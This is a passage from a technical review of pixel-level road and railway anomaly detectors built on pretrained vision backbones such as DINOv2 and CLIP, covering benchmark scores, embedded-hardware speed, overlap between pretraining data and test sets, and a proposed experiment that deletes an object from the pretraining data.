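| DINOv2, small | 87.5 / 1.8 | 0.2 / 70.5 |
| DINOv3, small | 78.9 / 14.6 | 0.3 / 62.1 |

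PixOOD does about as well on the road with the small DINOv2 as with the published large version. De Martino and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 does worse because its patches are 16 by 16 pixels instead of 14 by 14, so it has about a quarter fewer of them.

AP falls almost to the level of chance when detectors are scored on the whole frame instead of only the road. Random guessing gives an AP equal to the share of anomaly pixels, which is around 0.1% in LostAndFound. De Martino and colleagues attribute the drop to false alarms away from the road and conclude that road-only evaluation overstates how well detectors would perform in real use.

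That conclusion is sound for the detector they tested, but the collapse is probably weak evidence about DINOv2. Their formula combines all 19 classes, yet their road score is close to the 85.1 that Vojíř and colleagues report for the road-class variant on LostAndFound-NoKnown and far above the 51.8 for the per-class variant. If they used the road-class variant, we should expect false alarms away from the road. PixOOD's unified variant with the large DINOv2 reached an AP of 69.4 over the whole image on Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

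For railways, de Martino and colleagues trained the same detectors on RailSem19, a set of railway scenes labelled with its own 19 classes. They tested the detectors on OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 frames of real railway scenes with artificial obstacles, such as a cow on the tracks. The table gives AP / FPR95 for the whole frame at three image widths.

| Backbone | 1,792 pixels | 896 pixels | 640 pixels |
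|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 43.6 / 30.1 | 46.8 / 31.6 | 39.5 / 37.4 |
| DINOv3, small | 56.8 / 29.8 | 24.9 / 45.6 | 10.6 / 56.4 |

These scores are far below the 87.5 on the road, but the railway test also covers the whole frame, so the change of domain is not the only reason. Of the two backbones, DINOv3 scores 13 points higher at the highest resolution but much lower at the others. Its larger patches could explain why it needs a high resolution, but not why it did worse on LostAndFound, where the images were even wider. Which backbone is better evidently depends on the scenes and the resolution, and a ranking from one benchmark does not carry over to another.

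### Speed on embedded hardware

De Martino and colleagues aimed for 25 frames per second on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. Even with the small DINOv2 and images 640 pixels wide, the original PixOOD code ran at only 4.3 frames per second. Most of the time went into the last step, which calculates the likelihood ratios on the CPU, one class at a time.

PixOOD reduces each patch to two numbers per class, so De Martino and colleagues could calculate the anomaly score in advance for a 200 by 200 grid of these values and store the results in a table for each class. At test time, the graphics processor looks up the four nearest entries and interpolates between them. Moving the scoring step to the graphics processor raised the speed to 16 frames per second with almost no change in AP, and compiling the whole system for the hardware raised it to 75. The system reached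 182 frames per second on a desktop graphics card.

The high speed and the high accuracy come from different configurations. The AP of 87.5 on the road was measured with images 2,048 pixels wide, while the 75 frames per second were measured with images 640 pixels wide, at which AP on the railway test was 39.5. DINOv2 reached its best railway AP, 46.8, at 896 pixels, where it still ran at 35.5 frames per second. At that width, DINOv3 ran at 19.7 frames per second, below the target, and its best railway result needs images twice as wide. The timings exclude loading and preparing the images.

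### BRAVO: bad weather and unknown objects together

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge that scored how well models recognise familiar things in conditions such as fog and how well they notice unfamiliar ones. Some test images show real fog, night, rain or snow. Others are Cityscapes scenes with artificial raindrops, lens flare or replaced road surfaces. The images with unknown objects come from SegmentMeIfYouCan and from 656 Cityscapes scenes into which a generative model painted objects of 26 kinds.

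The semantic score S measures whether a network labels the known classes correctly and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. The second score, O, measures how well low confidence identifies unknown objects. The BRAVO index is their harmonic mean,

2·S·O / (S + O),

which stays low unless both scores are high. One entry had a respectable S of 66.3 but an O of 22.5, and its index was only 33.6.

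| Entry, trained on Cityscapes only | Known classes (S) | Unknown objects (O) | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 large, linear layer | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| DINOv2 small, linear layer | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |
| PixOOD with a ResNet-101 classifier | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| ImageNet small, linear layer | 62.8 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| RbA with Swin-B | 27.7 | 59.2 | 37.7 |

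*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) describes a very simple design that won by almost 17 points. Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman attached a small segmentation decoder to DINOv2 and fine-tuned the whole network on Cityscapes. To detect unknown objects, they used maximum softmax, a rule that performs badly with older networks.

A comparison of two small vision transformers is the best evidence in the challenge on the effect of pretraining. Replacing ImageNet weights with DINOv2 weights raised AP on unknown objects from 30.0 to 58.9 and accuracy on known classes from 44.9 to 66.5. The ImageNet weights came from the 1,000-category version of the dataset, which is much smaller than the one used to pretrain UNO's backbone, so the comparison overstates DINOv2's advantage over the strongest conventional detectors. Larger models helped only up to a point, and the giant DINOv2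 did slightly worse on unknown objects than the large one.

The decoder also mattered. Mask2Former detected unknown objects best, with an FPR95 of 4.5, but its confidence poorly predicted its mistakes on known classes. Across all submissions, scores on known classes and unknown objects were uncorrelated (−0.05), so a network that performs well in snow and lens flare is no more likely than another to detect an unknown object.

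A second track allowed training on several street datasets. Vu and colleagues were surprised that the extra data did not improve the results. InternImage won this track with an index of 62.6, well below the winner of the Cityscapes-only track. PixOOD with the same decoder entered both tracks. Adding BDD100K images raised its semantic score from 46.1 to 52.3 but lowered its score on unknown objects from 83.5 to 72.7. Training on a wider range of normal streets may cause the method to classify more anomalies as normal, though the team also changed the training crop size.

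*Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) later tested EoMT on BRAVO. EoMT processes object queries inside DINOv2's own transformer instead of in a separate decoder. It reached an AP of 89.7 on unknown objects, while DINOv2 with an adapter and a Mask2Former decoder scored 68.7 and Swin with Mask2Former scored 56.8. The two DINOv2 designs are 21.0 points apart, and the weaker one is 11.9 points ahead of Swin, so how a network uses its pretrained backbone can matter more than which backbone it has.

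The *BRAVO Challenge* (2025), the successor run by the same UNCV workshop, used the same test images and added a track for networks trained only on synthetic scenes.

### New places and new objects

Testing in a different country or with a different camera shows whether what a detector has learned as normal carries over. ISSU gives good evidence that it does for road surfaces, but much less so for their surroundings. The change of setting does not make the objects new to DINOv2, because tyres, bins, traffic cones and cows are common in photographs from all over the world.

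The way researchers collect test images makes rare objects unlikely. Chan and colleagues describe the anomalies in the Anomaly Track, part of a benchmark that BRAVO reuses, as a random sample of what openly licensed web images show. Galesso and colleagues took the ADE-OoD images from existing photo collections. The painted objects in BRAVO come from a generative model, which would have difficulty generating objects missing from its training images.

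ISSU is closer to what a car would encounter because its images were recorded from vehicles. But Laskar and colleagues selected the anomalies by their class and their distance from the road, without checking how often such objects appear in pretraining data. PixOOD's AP of 92.3 therefore shows that it can find a tyre on an Indian road after training on European images, but not whether it could find an object absent from the pretraining images.

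## What the pretraining data already contained

A benchmark can test a model on unknown objects only if the model's pretraining data lacks them. This absence is doubtful for several standard test sets, because their images, like most pretraining images, come from the open web.

### Where the test images came from

Lis and colleagues released the RoadAnomaly photographs in 2019, and Chan and colleagues collected the Anomaly Track photographs from the web between August 2019 and August 2021. All of them were therefore online before the release of LAION-2B in 2022 and DINOv2 in 2023.

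Animals are the most common anomalies in both RoadAnomaly and the Anomaly Track. Reichard and colleagues count animals in 30 of RoadAnomaly's 60 images. Of the Anomaly Track's 100 test images, 59 show only animals as anomalies, 23 show only vehicles such as jet skis, rickshaws and carriages, and 7 show both. The remaining 11 show other anomalies, such as cones or tents.

For the Obstacle Track, by contrast, Chan and colleagues took the photographs themselves in Switzerland and Germany and placed the obstacles, choosing from available objects that could plausibly end up on a street. A crawler that collects pictures from web pages would probably miss these photographs, because they seem to have reached the web only inside downloadable datasets, but the objects in them are ordinary.

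### Three kinds of exposure

A pretrained detector's training data may already contain the test photograph itself, other pictures of the same kind of object as the anomaly, or pictures in which someone has outlined and named such an object.

The pretraining data may include test photographs from the web-based sets. Chan and colleagues published the source of every Anomaly Track image, so researchers could search for these images in LAION-2B, the open collection used to pretrain VL4AD's encoder. Zhong and colleagues do not report such a check. DINOv2's developers removed web images that closely resembled those in the datasets they planned to evaluate on, which left 744 million candidates, but nothing indicates that this filter covered the road anomaly sets. Leaked photographs would help less than leaked labels, because neither CLIP nor DINOv2 learns which pixels in a photograph count as anomalous.

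The pretraining data almost certainly included animals. Of DINOv2's 142 million training images, almost four fifths come from ImageNet or resemble ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet has hundreds of animal categories. Another two million resemble photographs from two datasets, one of bird species and one of cat and dog breeds.

DINOv2 also learned from many street scenes. Its developers sorted their web images into 100,000 clusters of similar pictures. For a small dataset such as Cityscapes, they found every cluster that matched more than three of its images, took 10,000 pictures from each, and kept at most a million. For the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, this produced 1.39 million web pictures, of which a million went into the training set. They added another million in the same way using KITTI, another driving dataset, and included 1.4 million street photographs from Mapillary directly.

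These 3.4 million images are only 2.4% of the total, but they complicate comparisons between backbones. When DINOv2 beats an ImageNet backbone on road anomalies, part of its advantage may come from representing ordinary streets better rather than from covering more kinds of object. PixOOD trains its own components only on Cityscapes, but its frozen backbone was pretrained on more than 300 similar web images for every Cityscapes training image.

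Labelled outlines are the most direct form of exposure. VL4AD's decoder trained for 50 epochs on COCO scenes with outlines and class names before it trained on Cityscapes. The outlier prompts that Zhong and colleagues used for the Anomaly Track include nine specific animals, from dog to elephant, and COCO has a category for each. COCO has no category for the four vehicles in the prompts, which include the caravans that VL4AD mistook for trucks.

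The RoadAnomaly results for single objects fit the same pattern. Without prompts, VL4AD did worst on cones and tyres, which have no COCO category, and better on animals, boulders and cardboard, which COCO's labels cover in some form. This evidence is only suggestive, because the groups are small and a dark tyre is hard to see on asphalt anyway.

Chan and colleagues' results by type of anomaly are a better test. Their versions of maximum softmax and maximized entropy use the same network architecture, but maximized entropy also trains on COCO images that contain none of the Cityscapes classes. The other two methods in the table are image resynthesis, which redraws the scene from the predicted labels and looks for differences, and embedding density, which models the features of normal pixels.

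| Method | COCO images in training | Animals, AP | Vehicles, AP | Other anomalies, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | no | 25.2 | 30.2 | 26.1 |
| Embedding density | no | 43.9 | 30.3 | 24.2 |
| Image resynthesis | no | 51.4 | 57.8 | 40.4 |
| Maximized entropy | yes | 92.2 | 79.0 | 51.6 |

Compared with maximum softmax, maximized entropy gains 67 points on animals, 49 on vehicles and about 26 on other anomalies, though the last figure comes from only 11 images. The gain is largest for animals, which have labelled examples in COCO. It is also large for vehicles, although COCO has no category for jet skis, rickshaws or carriages, so the detector must have learned something that applies beyond COCO's categories.

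Papers usually count only deliberate training on outliers as exposure. Reichard and colleagues, for example, list Clipomaly among the methods without out-of-distribution data. They acknowledge that CLIP's web data contained many concepts and that any knowledge of unknown objects comes indirectly from this pretraining. The label follows the field's convention, but it does not mean the anomalies were new to the model.

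### How recognition depends on frequency

An object can appear in the pretraining data but too rarely for the model to learn it well. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how strongly performance depends on frequency. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each appears in five pretraining collections of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. A pair counted only if the caption named the concept and an automatic image tagger also found it in the picture. They then tested 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

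Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency. For a concept that appears f times, accuracy is roughly

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀ f,

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Suppose that b is 10 points and that a model recognises a concept with 1,000 pretraining images 40% of the time. It then needs 10,000 images to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. Each further gain of 10 points costs ten times as many images as the model has already used.

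The trend could arise simply because a common concept is more likely to have pretraining images that closely resemble the test images. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million most similar images from a collection of 200 million and analysed models trained on the rest. Performance fell substantially, which suggests that near-copies of test images help, but it still depended on concept frequency. The same dependence appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

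More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. Using a different web collection would make little difference, because concept frequencies were strongly correlated between collections (coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97). An object that is rare in one model's training data is therefore likely to be rare in another's, and combining two foundation models may not make up for the shortage of examples.

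Udandarao and colleagues built a test set of 130,000 images of the 290 least frequent concepts, including eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the larger models, among which each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 more points on the rare concepts.

This study provides only limited evidence about roads because it measured whether models could name, retrieve or draw a concept, which is harder than noticing that something is not asphalt. In addition, many of the rare concepts are species that resemble common ones, so a low score may reflect confusion between similar birds. The study did not include DINOv2, which has no text encoder to test in this way.

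Some separate evidence on DINOv2 comes from Dollar Street, a set of 16,073 photographs from 289 households in 54 countries. The task is to recognise 94 concepts that look different from home to home. DINOv2's largest version scored 89.7 on images from Europe and 74.0 on images from Africa. It scored 90.5 on images from high-income homes and 67.4 on images from low-income homes. The kinds of object are the same across these groups, so the scores probably differ because DINOv2's training data contains fewer examples of some versions of them.

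Newer work supports the link between frequency and performance. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same log-linear trend across the ImageNet classes for models trained on LAION-400M. Its method samples rare concepts more often during training. With half as many training samples, the resulting model beat a standard one on rare classes and did almost as well on common ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the frequencies, and it suggests that developers can reduce the problem if they know which objects are rare. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) cites several studies in which vision-language models do much worse on rare objects than on common ones.

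CLIP has the added difficulty of learning from captions, which leave out much of what a picture shows. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds that words relevant to reasoning about time and similar abilities are rare in LAION. Debris at the edge of a road may also be rare in captions, since few people would mention it. DINOv2 avoids this problem by learning without text.

*LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark designed to be out of distribution even for models trained on web-scale data. But it uses unusual image distortions rather than unfamiliar objects, so it does not fill this gap in the road benchmarks.

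### A finite list of prompts

An object that is common in the pretraining data can still be unknown to a model when it is used. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that broad training alone does not enable CLIP-like models to handle unknown objects. However much pretraining it has had, such a model picks the closest name on a list, so an object missing from the list gets a wrong name unless a separate rule rejects it.

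How much this matters depends on how well the rejection rule works. Miller and colleagues tested six classifiers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, once with all 1,000 class names and once with each image's correct name removed. Every answer in the second test is wrong, so a good rule should reject it. CLIP classified 31,023 images correctly in the first test. At a softmax threshold that kept 95% of these correct answers, only 46.2% of all accepted answers were correct. These figures imply that the threshold accepted about 69% of the answers it should have rejected.

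ImageNet is a harder test than a road benchmark in one respect, because many of its classes are similar. It has more than a hundred dog breeds, so removing the name of one leaves many close matches, while a cow has no close match among the 19 driving classes. VL4AD's good results on animals are consistent with this. The caravans are harder to separate because they closely resemble the known vehicle classes.

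Lack of exposure can't explain the failures in this test either. ImageNet's objects are mostly familiar from the web, and CLIP recognised 62% of the images when the right name was available. Pretraining on images of an object is therefore not enough for a model to reject it when its name is missing.

Replacing softmax confidence with entropy, the score that Clipomaly uses, made little difference. For CLIP, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 71.5 to 72.3. LanguageBind had the largest gain in precision at the 95% setting, from 54.7 to 58.4. Entropy cannot detect an object that closely matches one wrong name.

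Another reply is to add prompts that mean "none of these". Some object detectors already include a "background" prompt, and Miller and colleagues also tried meaningless strings such as "braxl". In the table, an open-set error is a wrong answer for an object whose name is missing from the list. The task score is accuracy on ImageNet for CLIP and ImageBind, and mean average precision on COCO for the detectors ViLD and OV-DETR.

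| Model | Extra prompts | Open-set errors | Precision at 95% recall | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 50,000 | 46.2 | 62.1 |
| CLIP | 2,500 random words | 35,092 | 49.8 | 57.3 |
| ImageBind | none | 50,000 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 22,872 | 66.1 | 68.4 |
| ViLD | "background" | 1,485,600 | 7.5 | 46.4 |
| ViLD | "background" and 100 random words | 1,088,725 | 2.7 | 47.3 |
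| OV-DETR | none | 1,485,600 | 5.9 | 43.0 |
| OV-DETR | 100 random words | 239,118 | 27.0 | 40.1 |

(The error count of 1,485,600 is exactly 300 per image, which looks like a fixed limit on the detectors' output. Precision is the more informative column.)

Extra prompts helped ImageBind and OV-DETR considerably but somewhat reduced their performance on the task itself. They barely helped CLIP and made ViLD worse. For some of the classifiers, the random words mainly caught low-confidence errors that a threshold would have removed anyway. A "background" prompt is therefore not a general solution, although Yan and Elger's road-specific prompts raised AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

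Listing every noun does not work either. When Miller and colleagues added related names from WordNet, the classifiers got worse at both naming known objects and rejecting unknown ones, because each new name is another chance for a wrong match.

Clipomaly's image tagging is the most promising response because it adds only one suitable name per image, which avoids most of this competition. Tagging replaces a short list of names with a much longer one, but the tagger's training data still limits that list. If the tagger doesn't recognise an object, it may offer no useful name, and the final segmentation can then only label the object as one of the 19 known classes or with a name for something else.

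None of this applies directly to PixOOD or SAFe, which measure how far a pixel's features lie from normal ones and can flag an object without a name for it. Whether they flag an unfamiliar object depends on where its features fall.

### The case that pretraining solves the problem

A car can avoid an obstacle without naming it. The detector has to notice that a pixel does not belong to a known class such as road, car or person, which requires a good description of the known classes. These are among the most photographed things on the web. On this view, the frequency studies measure the wrong ability, because a model that confuses two species of snake may still give both of them features very unlike those of asphalt.

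DINOv2's features give this argument some support. In the DINOv2 paper, splitting an image's patches at a threshold along the direction in which their features vary most separated the main object from the background, although the model was not trained to do this. Matching patches between images paired the wing of an aeroplane with the wing of a bird. The features apparently describe general properties, such as standing out from a background or having a certain kind of part, that an object can have without belonging to a familiar category.

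Unfamiliar objects also consist largely of familiar parts. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* points out that models handle rare combinations of colour and object well, because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse. A crushed machine part may be rare, but bent metal, flaking paint and the shadow under a solid object are common.

The Obstacle Track provides the best benchmark evidence that detection doesn't depend on having seen the test image. SAFe leads there without training on outliers, and its backbone's pretraining data probably didn't include the track's photographs. But the obstacles are common things, so the result doesn't show that SAFe could detect them without having seen similar objects in pretraining.

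### The case that pretraining moves the problem

Pretraining adjusts a network so that its features are useful for the image patches in the training set. The training objective does not determine where in feature space a patch unlike any of these should fall.

Suppose features have only two dimensions and almost all road patches lie within 2 units of the point (0, 0). A cow at (6, 5) is 7.8 units away and easy to flag. A torn sheet of grey insulation, which hardly appears in the pretraining data, might land at (5, 4), 6.4 units away, and be just as easy to flag. But it might instead land at (0.8, 1.1), only 1.4 units away and in the middle of the road patches. In that case no distance threshold separates it from the road, and a better scoring rule cannot help because the features do not distinguish the two.

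Pretraining may even encourage such losses. DINOv2 learns to ignore some differences in appearance by matching different crops of the same image. Training rewards separating an object from its surroundings if the data contains thousands of examples of it, but does little to reward distinguishing grey insulation from a patch of worn asphalt if the data contains hardly any insulation.

Exposure during pretraining can also explain the good benchmark scores, since the test sets contain mostly objects that are common on the web. If so, the scores would fall on rarer objects, as CLIP's accuracy does on rare concepts.

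The argument is right that good scores on common objects guarantee nothing about rare ones, but its supporting evidence comes almost entirely from recognition. Worse recognition of a rare bird does not show that the bird's features resemble those of a road, and the caravans show confusion between two kinds of vehicle, not between an object and the ground. The risk therefore seems greatest for objects that resemble a known class or the road surface, and smaller for solid objects with clear outlines. Studies still need to measure how often the features of rarely photographed objects fall among those of normal pixels.

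### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test would delete every image that shows one kind of object, such as traffic cones, from the pretraining data and train the backbone again. Researchers would train a second backbone on the same collection with an equal number of random images removed, to control for the amount of data. They would then build the same detector on each backbone, without COCO labels or pasted outliers that could reintroduce the cones.

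The result to look at is the change in missed objects. Let m be the share of objects that a detector misses at a fixed rate of false alarms. The effect of the missing exposure is

D = (m_filtered − m_control) for cones − (m_filtered − m_control) for other anomalies.

If the filtered version misses 35% of cones and 14% of other anomalies, and the control version misses 10% and 12%, then D = (35 − 10) − (14 − 12) = 23 points. A value that large would mean that detection depends on the object having appeared in the pretraining data, while a value near zero would support the view that it does not.

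A model trained without cows can still learn from horses and sheep, so a stricter version of the test would remove all large animals from the training data. Comparing the two results would show how much the features carry over from related objects. The test should also include both objects that stand out from the road and objects that resemble it, since the two sides differ most on the latter.

Deleting an object from the training data is difficult. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes a filter used in a related experiment on vision-language models. The filter removes an image-text pair if the caption names the object or if CLIP rates the image as too similar to "a photo of a" followed by the object's name. The second check catches mislabelled pictures, such as zebras with a caption about giraffes. Filtering removed at most 9%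 of the data, but according to the paper, less direct traces of the objects may remain and make the results look better than they should.

That experiment does not answer the question for roads, because it removed objects only from the data used to join a vision model to a language model. The objects were already in both models' pretraining data. A road test would have to remove objects from the vision model's pretraining data. This would be expensive but feasible, as Udandarao and colleagues analysed CLIP models trained on a filtered collection of 150 million images.

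A study using existing detectors would need fewer resources. Researchers could count how often each benchmark anomaly appears in LAION-2B and check whether VL4AD misses the rarer ones more often, after controlling for size, contrast and resemblance to a known class. They could also build randomly shaped objects that cannot have appeared on the web, photograph them on real roads, and test whether detectors miss them more often than familiar objects of the same size and colour.

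It is unclear whether anyone has run the deletion experiment on road scenes. PixOOD, VL4AD, UEM and SAFe all use pretrained backbones as released, so their published results cannot separate the effect of having an object in the pretraining data from the effect of generally better features.
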